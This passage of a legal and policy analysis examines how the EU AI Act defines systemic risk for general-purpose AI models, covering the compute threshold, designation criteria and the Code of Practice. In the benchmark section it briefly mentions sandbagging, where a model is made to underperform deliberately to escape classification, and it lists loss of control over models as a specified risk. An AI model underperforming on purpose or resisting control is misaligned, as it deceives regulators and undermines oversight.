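It makes more sense to apply the condition to every risk but to read "value chain" broadly enough to include people who use a model directly. Otherwise the definition would exclude the Commission's own main examples, such as someone using a chatbot to prepare a chemical attack, where nothing passes from one firm to another. The ability to give such help still spreads, because every product and user receives it along with the model. The word "can" also makes the condition easier to meet, because a fault that has so far appeared in one product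 may already be present in a thousand others.

### Whether reach is enough

These details feed into a larger disagreement about models that many people use but that are not among the most advanced.

On the narrow reading, every systemic risk must stem from frontier capability, and reach is only one way to show that its impact is significant. This reading follows the definition's word order, in which "specific to" describes the risk itself and "or" comes later, between the two sources of impact. A model without frontier capability would therefore pose no systemic risk, even with 200 million users.

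The main official support for this reading comes from paragraph 34 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission explains that a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities.

The Commission wrote that paragraph for providers who want to contest the classification of a model above the compute threshold, but the reasoning also applies to a popular, ordinary model below it. The guidelines are not final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

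On the broad reading, reach can be enough. The best evidence is a sentence in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which recommends treating a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence also supports the opposing reading, because it begins by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

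A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, makes the legal case for the broad reading. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) rely on that sentence and three other passages. Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with reach as well as capabilities, Annex XIII lists the number of users among the grounds for designating a model, and Article 3(65) itself mentions reach. They conclude that taking reach into account when classifying a model is legally feasible. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Its legal section does not explain how a risk from an ordinary model could be specific to frontier capabilities.

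Recitals can help a court choose between two possible meanings of an article, but they cannot override the article. This favours the narrow reading, because "specific to" is in the article, while the "or" that supports the broader reading is in a recital. Recital 110 does not change this, since a risk can grow with a model's reach and still need frontier capability to exist.

However, the narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. If the Commission designated a model without the most advanced capabilities because of its impact, the provider would have to assess the model's systemic risks, but on the narrow reading the model would have none. Either the Commission cannot use impact in this way, or the definition is broader than the narrow reading suggests.

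Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to define systemic risk by its harm, whatever its source, and to state separately which models carry the extra duties. Lawmakers could still exempt small companies or models below a certain level of capability to save costs or simplify enforcement, without implying that the exempted models are harmless. Under the present wording, the narrow reading has the stronger legal case, although the broad one better explains the power to designate a model for its impact.

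### A standard that moves

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Suppose 4,000 clinics use a model to summarise patients' notes. In January it scores 80 out of 100 on a demanding set of tests, and no other model does better. By December three other models score 95. The clinics still use the older model, which still scores 80. Any fault in it can do as much damage as before, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models.

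Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that the standard becomes unclear when progress slows, because many models are then about equally good and nobody can say which are "the most advanced". The Act does not specify whether the comparison is with the single best model, the best five or a larger group.

A relative standard makes some sense for deliberate misuse. If a better model is available, a criminal will probably use that one, so the older model adds less danger than it did when it was the best. The argument does not work for accidents, because the clinics using the older model do not become safer when another company releases a better one.

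In practice, a model is unlikely to lose its systemic-risk status suddenly. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above the compute threshold however capable its rivals become, unless the European Commission raises it. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects providers to assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life, and it would be strange if that duty ended as soon as competitors caught up. A court could avoid the problem by comparing each model with the best ones at the time of its release, but the Act doesn't specify a date for the comparison.

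### Up to an entire city

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, the disruption of whole sectors and harm to democratic processes. Kutterer reports that these three were already included when negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. The recital also lists the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction that "could affect up to an entire city", an entire domain of activity or an entire community.

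A city of 800,000 has less than 0.2 per cent of the EU's roughly 450 million people, but serious effects there can be enough to make a risk systemic. A risk is therefore not local just because it is confined to one area. The words "up to" suggest that the harm need not reach every district of the city.

The other two examples do not depend on geography. A domain of activity could be court interpreting or air traffic control. A community could be 50,000 speakers of a minority language, spread over a thousand towns in several countries, who rely on the same translation tool. A fault that makes the tool useless in their language would affect nearly all of them.

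The recital requires a chain reaction and considerable negative effects, so a power cut that closes one office block would not qualify. The conditions in Article 3(65) also still apply, so the risk of a city-wide disaster has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, at least on the narrow reading.

### One city's hospitals

An invented case can test the readings. All six hospitals in a city of 800,000 people match arriving patients with their records and assign beds using the same program, which runs on a general-purpose model. A fault in the model makes it confuse patients with similar names. Doctors stop trusting the records, and the hospitals admit nobody for four days. Ambulances have to take patients to neighbouring towns. Several patients die on the way, and the emergency wards in those towns fill up.

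This disruption looks like the chain reaction in recital 110, and it harms public health, one of the interests in Article 3(65). The impact is probably significant if "Union market" has the wider meaning, but probably not if the meaning is purely economic, because four days of disruption in one city would barely affect the EU's economy. The fault is in the model, so other products can inherit it, and the value-chain condition is easily met unless nobody else uses the model. If the fault were in the bed program's own code, the definition would not apply, because the model would not be the source of the risk.

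The table assumes the wider meaning of "Union market". It shows whether the risk is systemic for three kinds of model.

| Reading | One of the most advanced models | Ordinary model with very many users | Ordinary model used only in this city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, "specific to" means "caused only by" | No | No | No |
| Narrow, "specific to" means "increased by" | Only if advanced capabilities made the harm likelier or worse | No | No |
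| Broad, reach can be enough | Yes, on the same condition or if the model has wide reach | Yes | No |

On the strictest reading, even the provider of the most advanced model would not have to look for name confusion as a systemic risk before release, because weaker models confuse names too.

If "specific to" means "increased by", the answer depends on why the hospitals trusted the model. If they let it move patients and send ambulances without human approval because only the most advanced models could do that work, its capabilities made the harm worse. If a clerk used it only to look up names, a less advanced model would have done the same damage, and the risk would not be systemic.

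Under the broad reading, it matters how widely people use the model, including outside the hospitals. If thousands of firms rely on it, the same fault may be present but undetected in a school register or a benefits office. The hospital closures would then be the first visible sign of a much larger risk.

In the last column, every hospital in the city has closed and people have died, yet the risk is not systemic on any of the three readings. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that where people use a model, for example in healthcare, infrastructure or finance, could make its risk systemic. They describe this as another way to think about reach but leave it outside their study. If the law adopted that idea, the use of a model in six hospitals could count for more than its use by six million people to write birthday poems.

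### How the term entered the Act

Some of these problems stem from how the definition came about. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no class for systemic risk. According to Kutterer, suppliers of ready-made models were expected to cooperate with the makers of AI systems but had few duties of their own. Later that year, under Slovenia's Council presidency, a compromise text explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France then put it back in, and the member states agreed on their position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

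In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of all foundation models, whether or not they were among the most advanced. "Foundation model" was an earlier name for roughly what the Act calls a general-purpose model. Providers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(65) of the Act does not mention the environment by name.

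The special class for systemic risk came out of the final negotiations, which Spain chaired. Kutterer bases her account on a compromise proposal, leaked to the press, that was dated 7 December 2023, the day before the political agreement. She thinks time pressure, a fierce public debate about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the example of systemic risk in the Digital Services Act probably shaped the result.

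In Kutterer's December version of the definition, a systemic risk had a significant impact because of its reach "and with" negative effects on health, safety and the other interests. The final text has "or due to" instead. This change is important because the December version seems to have required both wide use and serious harm, while either can now make the impact significant. Kutterer wrote in January 2024, before the final text was available, so she could not explain the change.

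Both versions contain the words "specific to". The negotiators relaxed the condition about impact but kept the link to advanced capabilities, which gives the narrow reading some further support. Kutterer had already asked whether that link would keep a known risk in smaller models outside the rules even after it became systemic.

### A threshold or a stand-in for uncertainty?

Carey argues that these are more than drafting faults. A threshold lets people know in advance what will count, as a speed limit does, but in his view the Act's concept of systemic risk does not. Lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models would do, and they left that question open in the law while writing as if it had an answer.

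He argues that the law depends on scientists to say which dangers are real, but research on these models is too young to give firm answers. The definition of high-impact capabilities is based on existing models, although the law is supposed to prevent future harm. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. Yet the model must be placed either inside or outside the systemic-risk class, with no degrees in between. He concludes that uncertainty about the technology has made the law uncertain too, so companies and regulators have to work out what the rules mean as they go along.

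Carey illustrates the danger of turning unsettled science into law with an older EU rule on fishing nets. The rule set precise sizes for the holes so that small fish could escape and stocks would survive. Scientists later questioned this approach, because taking the larger fish removes those most likely to produce large offspring.

Carey also criticises the Act for separating models from systems. The Act places systemic risk in the model, but people come to harm through the products that contain the model. In the hospital case, the model's provider might have to look for the fault, while the maker of the bed program would have no duty to assess systemic risk. Carey calls this a blind spot, though he accepts that extra duties for every downstream firm could overburden small companies.

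A reasonable reply to Carey's main thesis is that a law about fast-changing technology needs some open language, because precise rules soon go out of date. The Act's own history supports this. The 2021 proposal relied on a list of uses, and ChatGPT made it look incomplete within two years. Recital 111 calls for the compute threshold to change as methods and hardware improve. The European Commission can adapt that threshold and must review the Act regularly. Carey accepts that detailed rules make it harder for regulators to respond to surprises, and he does not want to leave these models unregulated.

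But the reply is more convincing for some parts of the definition than for others. It is sensible to keep the measure of capability open because technology changes quickly. How many people must be at risk before a harm counts as systemic, however, is a political question, and the answer does not change whenever a company releases a new model. California's law shows that a legislature can set a threshold number of deaths without predicting which technology will cause them.

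It also matters who decides what the definition leaves open. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* argues that the approach to systemic risk in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act challenges key principles of the EU's constitutional order because it involves value choices. One such choice is whether a small effect on an election matters more than a large effect on one city's health. As Carey explains, the EU treaties allow the Commission to change only non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, the instrument it would use to change the compute threshold. Adding a minimum number of victims to Article 3(65) would almost certainly be an essential change, which only the Parliament and the Council could make.

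## How well does training compute mark the boundary?

A company about to release a model needs to know whether the duties in Article 55 apply to it, and cannot wait for a court to decide what "specific to" means. Under the AI Act, the answer depends mainly on training compute, which the company can work out for itself, though the Commission can add models not captured by this measure.

### Two routes into the class

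The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to be classed as having systemic risk. Under point (a), the model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts.

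The compute threshold is part of the first route. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model below the threshold can also have such capabilities, since one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may still match the best models of its day. The wording of Article 51 puts such a model in the systemic-risk class even if the Commission has not noticed it.

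The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines plays this down by calling the first route the "compute threshold condition" and presenting designation as the way to deal with models below the threshold. So a provider whose model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP will probably assume that it has no extra duties until the Commission contacts it.

### From notification to reassessment

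The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model qualifies by the first route to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. If a company commits on 3 March to a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it has until 17 March to notify the Commission, even though the model does not exist yet.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would be sure one to four weeks before the main training run that it would cross the threshold. Nobody can test the model at that point, so an early notice gives the Commission a warning but little information about risk. The study recommends a second, fuller notice after training and another when the model is final.

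The provider can attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, such as a lack of high-impact capabilities. According to the FAQ, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so a provider cannot delay the duties by submitting weak arguments.

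The Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to report, or one that qualifies under the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Article 52 offers this way of leaving the category only to providers of designated models. A provider whose model was classified under the presumption can present its arguments with the notification, but the article sets out no procedure for trying again three years later, when the model may be obsolete.

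The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not appear to have published a list or any designation decision, so outsiders have to rely on estimates and on what companies disclose.

### What counts towards designation

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

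- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
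- whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Reaching that number settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment and decide whether the model belongs in the class. The annex sets no corresponding figure for end-users.

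The annex gives the criteria no weights. Under the Basel method for banks, each of five categories contributes a fifth of the score, but the Commission could let one criterion outweigh the other six. This flexibility helps with unusual models, but it also makes designation hard to predict and leaves a provider that wants to challenge a decision with no formula to check it against.

### Doing the sum

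Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a Commission example that fits the formula, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

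| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 0.75 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 per cent |

The American company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25, to the Austrian regulator RTR. A Chinese company released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the table gives the "active" number. Using the total in the formula by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 and place the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

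Llama used more than eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, but it was not the better model. In DeepSeek's own results from December 2024, V3 was about level with Llama on general knowledge and clearly ahead in mathematics. Even if DeepSeek slightly overstated V3's performance, the two models had similar ability, yet only Llama was above the compute threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are now far behind the best models, and neither would meet the definition of high-impact capabilities today. However, the presumption still applies to Llama 3.1 405B, and it never applied to DeepSeek-V3.

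The formula also shows that the first three criteria in Annex XIII overlap, because compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If a Commission official finds that a model scores high on all three, those scores are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be.

### What the threshold misses

The most obvious reason a capable model can stay under the threshold is efficient training, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 could then be matched with 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. The later models would be as dangerous as the first, but the law would not presume that they pose systemic risk, because the presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP.

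Another way is distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. If training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that compute also counted towards the student's total, the student would be well above the threshold.

Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but does not specify whether the compute used to train the model that generated the data also counts. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a large model as general-purpose if the large model was itself general-purpose. This concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and does not by itself settle the question for systemic risk.

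Some abilities also appear after the main training run, often with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning, on this later stage. Including the training of V3, the model on which R1 was built, the total would be roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

The rules are looser still when another company does the later training. According to the Commission's FAQ, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm could use a thousandth of that to train the model to find weaknesses in industrial software without becoming a model provider.

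The threshold also leaves out the compute a model uses each time somebody runs it, called inference-time or test-time compute. A model can give better answers if it works on a question for longer, an approach that OpenAI's o1 made well known in 2024. If a model spends a minute on a problem in one product and an hour in another, the second product may solve problems that the first cannot, even though the model's training compute is the same in both.

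The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and split a long task into steps, does not add to training compute. Nor does scalability, which probably refers to how easily someone can run a large number of copies at once.

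Scaffolding raises a further problem because the firm that builds it may not be the one that made the model. A provider might test a modest model before release and find nothing alarming. Six months later, a software company might connect the model to a web browser, a payment account and a program that restarts it whenever it stops. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider the tools a model has access to, but someone must first notice the new product.

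### What it catches without much reason

Wrongly including a model is less dangerous than missing one, though it costs providers money and takes up regulators' time. Llama 3.1 405B is ageing but remains above the fixed compute threshold. Because it was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, by which time the model will be three years old. The Commission could in principle end up checking the safety work on a model that few people still use.

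A model can also be weak from the start. A developer may train on poor data, choose a bad design or stop adjusting the model too early, and still use a lot of compute. The rebuttal in Article 52 suits this case well, because the provider can submit poor benchmark results with its notification and the Commission can remove the model from the systemic-risk class.

Growth in computing power makes these cases more common. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in roughly a year and a half. If the trend continued, a threshold that singled out the very largest models when lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023 would be about a hundred times too low to do so by the end of 2026.

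### Why regulators still count operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) nevertheless argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. They cite a combination of advantages: compute is related to capability and risk, it can be quantified, developers know it early, and outsiders can check it. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so the two works are not independent support for this view.

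Probably the best argument for using training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Benchmarks require a finished model, and user counts require a product that people have already adopted. By then, someone may have stolen the model, or the provider may have published it for anyone to download.

The Commission says in its questions and answers that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The threshold therefore spares nearly all universities and small firms, and places the duties on companies that can afford a team of safety testers.

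The figure is also fairly hard to manipulate, because there are two ways to calculate it. One is the formula with parameters and tokens, and the other multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and their actual speed. PPC Land gives another of the Commission's examples, a model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. If a provider's two estimates are far apart, the AI Office has a reason to ask questions.

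But both estimates use information from the provider. Erben and colleagues see no standard method that works for every type of model, and doubt that regulators could reliably find undeclared training runs without new legal powers or international agreements. Cloud companies could help, since they know how much computing each customer buys, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities demand their records. Surprisingly good benchmark results might also reveal a hidden training run.

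Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally led to better prediction of the next token. Compute is a weaker predictor of average results across many tasks, and an unreliable one for any single task. That is awkward for a law about systemic risk, because a regulator worried about biological weapons cares much more about a model's skill in biology than about its average across many subjects.

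These findings support using compute to decide which models to examine first. They give much less support to using it as the final test of which models are dangerous, and Heim and Koessler do not propose that. The AI Act falls between these two uses. A provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties at once but can object, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

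### Measuring capability directly

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest testing models on a basket of benchmarks and combining the results into one score. The basket could cover general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics, programming and machine-learning work. They work through an example with four of the benchmarks and more than 30 models.

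The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for patterns in many measurements. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can explain most of the differences between them. In earlier research that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three factors explained 97 per cent of the differences. A benchmark that is more closely related to the main pattern gets more weight in the combined score.

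The regulator then chooses a reference model. Suppose, for simplicity, that four benchmarks have equal weight. The reference model gets 70, 50, 75 and 90 points, an average of 71.25. A new model gets 80, 45, 85 and 90, an average of 75. The new model has high-impact capabilities by this measure, although it does worse on one of the benchmarks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference in their example, but stress that the choice is a legal and political one. They also want experts to update the benchmarks, the threshold and the reference model every six months. Without updates, GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, would by now be easy to outperform, and the score would become outdated, as the compute threshold does.

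This method would have treated DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B much more alike than compute did. It measures capabilities, the subject of the definition in Article 3(64), and it captures the benefits of good training data, which a count of operations cannot.

Benchmark testing has different weaknesses. A provider might deliberately make its model underperform, known as sandbagging, to stay out of the class. Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data and inflate the results. To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing a model that does badly on individual benchmarks. That seems sensible for general ability, but a specialised model could fail in mathematics and still be outstanding in virology. They warn that a programming test is a poor guide to biological capabilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for legal classification.

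Compute could provide an early estimate of a model's capabilities, which benchmarks could correct once the model exists. Article 51 already permits this, because the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act. Doing so would give providers below 10^25 FLOP a clearer idea of when the first route applies to them. Neither measure would help with an ordinary model that matters because of its audience. For such models, the Joint Research Centre's study of reach proposes a separate count of direct users.

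### Raise it, lower it or leave it

The law requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. People who agree that 10^25 is out of date disagree on whether to raise or lower it. The law firm Pinsent Masons set out both options after DeepSeek's efficient models attracted attention in early 2025. A higher threshold would reduce the large number of models in the class and suit the EU's wish to cut red tape. A lower one would recognise that developers can now build more capable models with less compute.

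Erben and colleagues recommend raising the training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure California's law already uses. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a higher one would let the authorities concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run, and recommend reviewing it twice a year.

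Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify frontier models has to rise as the frontier moves, while one meant to catch every model that can do a certain kind of damage has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The moving standard in Article 3(64) favours the first aim, but the clinics that keep using an ageing model are an argument for the second.

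Society may also adapt. Erben and colleagues give this as a reason to raise the threshold, because an alarming capability can become manageable once people build defences. That could be true of forged emails, if banks and their customers learn to check them, but it is less plausible for help with a virus that has no vaccine.

The more practical argument is about staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. If 40 models were above the threshold, the unit would have less than one person per model. However, providers carry out most of the required tests themselves, and the Commission can choose which to check. A shortage of inspectors is a reason to set priorities or hire more, but it does not show that one model on the list is safer than another.

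The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that lists a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

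Bertuzzi's "tens" is a journalist's forecast, not an official count, and no reliable public total seems to exist. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text as of 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it since.

The internal note also listed the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority, although it was unclear whether this meant no action in 2026. If the threshold rose to 10^26 before the criteria were clarified, every model between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption, including Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission could then keep the dangerous ones in the class only by showing that they have high-impact capabilities or by designating them under criteria that have no weights and, apparently, no record of use. Clarifying those criteria before raising the threshold, or at least at the same time, would be safer.

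### One line or several steps

Wherever the threshold is set, the duties change abruptly when a model crosses it. The provider of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has only the ordinary duties, unless someone establishes the model's capabilities or impact in another way. With 2 per cent more compute, all the duties in Article 55 apply as well. Digital Magazin describes this as a change of regime rather than a gradual increase. The abrupt change also gives developers a reason to stop just short of the threshold, or to choose a method of counting compute that keeps them below it.

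A graded scheme would add duties in steps. It might require incident reports for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, basic safety tests from 10^25 and the full programme from 10^26. Older models could move down a step as the frontier advanced, while remaining under supervision. Bank supervisors similarly require the banks on their list to hold between 1 and 2.5 per cent of extra capital, depending on each bank's score.

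Requirements are also harder to grade for AI models than for banks. A bank can hold half a percentage point more capital, but it is less clear how to scale an evaluation for biological weapons in the same way. Each step would have its own cutoff, so lawyers would have three or four boundaries to argue about instead of one. If compute is too rough a measure to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, it is also too rough to sort them into several grades.

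The Commission probably could not introduce such a scheme by itself. It said in its questions and answers that it might add further thresholds, but Article 51(3) only allows it to change how models qualify for the class. The duties are in Article 55, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to divide them into steps. Some flexibility exists without an amendment, since the Act calls for the Code of Practice to be proportionate to the risks and, on reporting, to take account of differences in size between providers.

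The case for duties that increase in steps is much stronger for incident reports than for expensive tests. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release or report serious incidents. They see the problem here as too little information rather than too much regulation. One might have expected them to favour lighter rules, since they criticise compute thresholds in general and the think tank that published their paper had support for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

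An incident report takes far less work than a full safety evaluation, and the Commission needs such information because it cannot designate a model for an impact that nobody has told it about. If an ordinary model causes similar accidents in five countries, five software companies may each know about one of them, and the AI Office may hear of none unless the products fall under another reporting rule.

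## Which risks does the Code of Practice treat as systemic, and who disagrees?

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class still has to decide which dangers to study. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how to do this. For companies that sign the Code of Practice, the Safety and Security chapter provides the details. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter for the Commission.

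### An open search and four fixed risks

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives signatories two tasks, one of which is an open search for risks. The company lists the risks its model could pose under the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long set of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

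When it compiles the list, the company must consider accidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

The other task involves no such decision. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks", which Appendix 1.4 lists:

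1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, for example if the model makes a weapon much easier to build.
2. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence, which covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
4. Harmful manipulation, in which the model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

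For each risk on the final list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The chapter requires none of this work for risks the company drops during the open search.

### Three conditions and six further signs

Appendix 1.2 lists the characteristics to look for in the open search, three essential and six contributing. The essential ones come from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain.

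This wording takes a position on two questions that the Act leaves open. It applies the condition about the value chain to every systemic risk, including one whose impact comes from reach. It also makes the link to advanced capabilities essential, as the narrow reading does, and lists reach only among the contributing characteristics.

The appendix does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much each one counts. A risk with all six would still not qualify as systemic if it lacked an essential characteristic. Apparently, the three essential characteristics could be enough on their own.

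Suppose recruiters across the EU use products built on one of the most advanced models to summarise job applications. The model describes applicants less favourably if their German or French shows that they grew up speaking another language. The table applies Appendix 1.2 to this case.

| Characteristic | Does the biased model have it? |
|---|---|
| Essential: specific to high-impact capabilities | Depends on the comparison with weaker models |
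| Essential: significant impact on the Union market | Yes, if the market includes equal treatment; harder to show if only money counts |
| Essential: can spread at scale along the value chain | Yes, because other products can inherit the bias |
| Contributing: grows with the model's capabilities | Unclear |
| Contributing: grows with reach | Yes |
| Contributing: can happen fast | In part; an update can change every product overnight, but the harm builds up over months |
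| Contributing: compounds or sets off other harm | Possibly; someone without a job may also be refused a flat |
| Contributing: hard or impossible to reverse | In part; an employer can reconsider, but only if somebody notices |
| Contributing: a few people or events cause disproportionate harm | Arguable; there is no attacker, but one choice of training data can affect thousands |

Most of the answers are debatable, and the first one can decide the outcome. Suppose the model helps sort two million applications a year, 200,000 of them from the affected group. At this stage, recruiters reject 30 per cent of applicants in the group and 25 per cent of equally qualified applicants outside it. The difference of five percentage points means 10,000 additional rejections a year.

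If an older, weaker model produced the same difference, the company could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. If the older model's difference were only two points, it would cause 4,000 additional rejections, and the new model would add another 6,000. The risk would then seem specific to those capabilities, at least if "specific to" means "increased by". The company chooses the older model, the languages and the test, so it could reach either conclusion without miscalculating.

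Some evidence suggests that this kind of bias can grow with capability. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, cites research on prejudice against African American English. Larger models were better at processing the dialect, but their outputs could also be more prejudiced against it. If this also holds for today's best models and for European languages, discrimination could meet the first condition. The research dates from early 2024, so a provider would need to repeat the test on its own model.

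### How discrimination left the main list

The first draft of the Code had six categories of risk instead of these four, and one of them was discrimination at scale. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, described that draft in Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024).

| Version | Main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, persuasion and manipulation, automated AI research, discrimination at scale | On the main list |
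| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, harmful manipulation | On a secondary list |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies must draw on in the open search |

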